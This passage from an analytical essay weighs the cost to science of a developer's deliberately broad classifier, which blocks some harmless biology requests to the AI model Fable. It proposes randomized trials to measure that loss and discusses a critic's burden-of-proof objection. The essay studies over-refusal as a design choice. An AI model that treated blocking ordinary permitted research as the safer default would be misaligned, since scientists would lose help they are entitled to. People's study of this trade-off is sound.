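The calculation assumes that each design succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a team's designs tend to succeed more often when its target is easy. If each team used only one model and submitted 20 designs whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would need 2.9 times as many designs, or about 9,000. Most of this problem disappears when every team uses both models on every target, because an easy target raises both models' success rates.

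Blinding would be imperfect, since regular users may recognise a model by its style or refusals. A count of successful designs also leaves out how long the scientists spent, so the teams should record their hours. The result would apply only to protein design, where the public benchmark already suggests a small gap. A second test should use long projects in which the scientist rarely checks on the model, because Mythos may have its largest lead there.

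### A lottery, time records and staggered updates

A lottery for verified access could show how access affects ordinary laboratories over a year or more. If more laboratories passed the security checks for Mythos than Anthropic could admit, it could draw lots among them and admit the others a year later. Admission by merit would introduce selection bias into a comparison of admitted and rejected laboratories. The free-credit programme has this problem because Anthropic considers a team's credentials and the potential impact of its project.

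If the yearly output of similar laboratories varies by half of the average, the lottery would need about 390 laboratories in each group to detect a 10 percent difference. A trial of that size is ambitious but possible, because the free-credit programme has already supported hundreds of projects and Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 partner organisations that could help with recruitment.

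But a g of 0.1 and a b of 0.2 would change finished results by only 2 percent, even in a laboratory that used the model for all its work. Detecting that change would take about 9,800 laboratories in each group. The lottery should therefore measure earlier steps, such as completed analyses or designs sent for testing, and b should be estimated with another method. The cheapest method is to ask laboratories to record how long each step takes and what they are waiting for. A few hundred of these records would show whether the blocked steps delay projects, though not whether a better model would lead scientists to choose better projects.

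Anthropic could also publish the number of requests and fallbacks in each field. Until then, laboratories could log their own fallbacks, because Anthropic tells Fable users whenever one occurs. But these counts would not narrow the total estimate much, because e is already the best-known factor.

Changes to the classifier offer another test, but the August update is a poor one. It mainly helped patients, students and clinicians, and it came at about the same time as a better fallback model, Opus 5. If biologists did more in September, nobody could tell which change was responsible. For the next update, Anthropic could give the narrower classifier to a randomly chosen half of accounts a month before the rest. The comparison would show how many more requests Fable answers and whether users finish more of their tasks. A month is too short to affect published research, but the trial could give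 a good estimate of g for the newly allowed work.

### Anthropic's case for blocking too much at first

Anthropic made its decision without a narrow estimate of the loss. Its priority in June was to release Fable safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Because malicious users can disguise a dangerous request as ordinary research, Anthropic deliberately blocked some requests that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

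The argument depends on a difference between the two kinds of mistake. A scientist whose request is blocked by mistake gets a weaker answer, and Anthropic can loosen the safeguard later. Nobody can undo a biological attack. How much this justifies depends on the probabilities. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of harm (an invented figure). The block is then worth its cost to science only if it reduces the yearly chance of an attack by at least the amount in this table:

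| Loss to science in a year | Reduction needed in the yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| $150 million | 1 in 6,700 |
| $1.4 billion | 1 in 700 |
| $19 billion | 1 in 53 |

Across this whole range, someone who believes the block lowers the chance by 1 in 20 should support it, and someone who believes the figure is 1 in 100,000 should oppose it. A better estimate of the loss would matter only to people whose estimates fall between those two figures. The estimate of the risk is at least as uncertain as the estimate of the loss, and evidence about it is harder to collect. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases show that worrying requests occur, but not how often a block prevents an attack, since "could have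 supported" also applies to a lot of legitimate dual-use research.

Anthropic's case for starting with a broad block was also stronger in June than it is now. A temporary block in return for an earlier release seems reasonable if the company soon narrows it. Anthropic narrowed it for everyday questions within two months, but five months after the launch professional biologists still had to apply to use Mythos. A permanent block with an application process doesn't cause the same loss as a few weeks of caution, so the original argument alone can't justify a permanent block.

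### Who should have to prove what

The best-known objection came within days of the launch. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, argues that all technology is dual-use, so whoever claims that one technology is dangerous enough to need strong regulation must prove it. This burden falls on Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. It would not fall on a developer that asked for no regulation, though people sometimes summarise the argument as a demand that AI developers in general prove their case.

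The biologist also complains that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's warnings, and so examined a biology benchmark that the company had made available. One question was about which human organ some data came from, but the genes were from a mouse. The biologist found several other apparent errors in about an hour, though admits that some of the criticisms might be mistaken. If the criticisms are right, they weaken the evidence on both sides of the calculation, because most of the values for g also come from Anthropic's own tests.

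Two of the biologist's other arguments weaken the case for the block less than they first seem to, because both imply a smaller loss from the block as well as a smaller benefit, and so can't show which is larger. The first is that biology depends on slow experiments, so even a very intelligent model can't speed it up dramatically. That would make b small, and the loss from the block small as well. But the biologist also expects frontier models to have the potential to save millions of lives, which is consistent with a small b only if the benefits come gradually or the models lead to much better decisions. The second argument is that Chinese models would match any restricted abilities in under a year. The block would then give little lasting protection, but scientists would also soon have a good substitute.

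The post makes a stronger case when it asks for evidence that others can check. A rule about the burden of proof decides what happens while the evidence is missing, and each side prefers the rule that favors it. It seems more useful to ask who can most easily supply the evidence. For the loss to science, that is clearly Anthropic, which has the fallback records and decides who gets access to Mythos. Anthropic has good reason not to publish its weapons tests in full, since they could help an attacker, but it could let independent biologists inspect them in confidence. The counts of blocked requests by field are much less sensitive.
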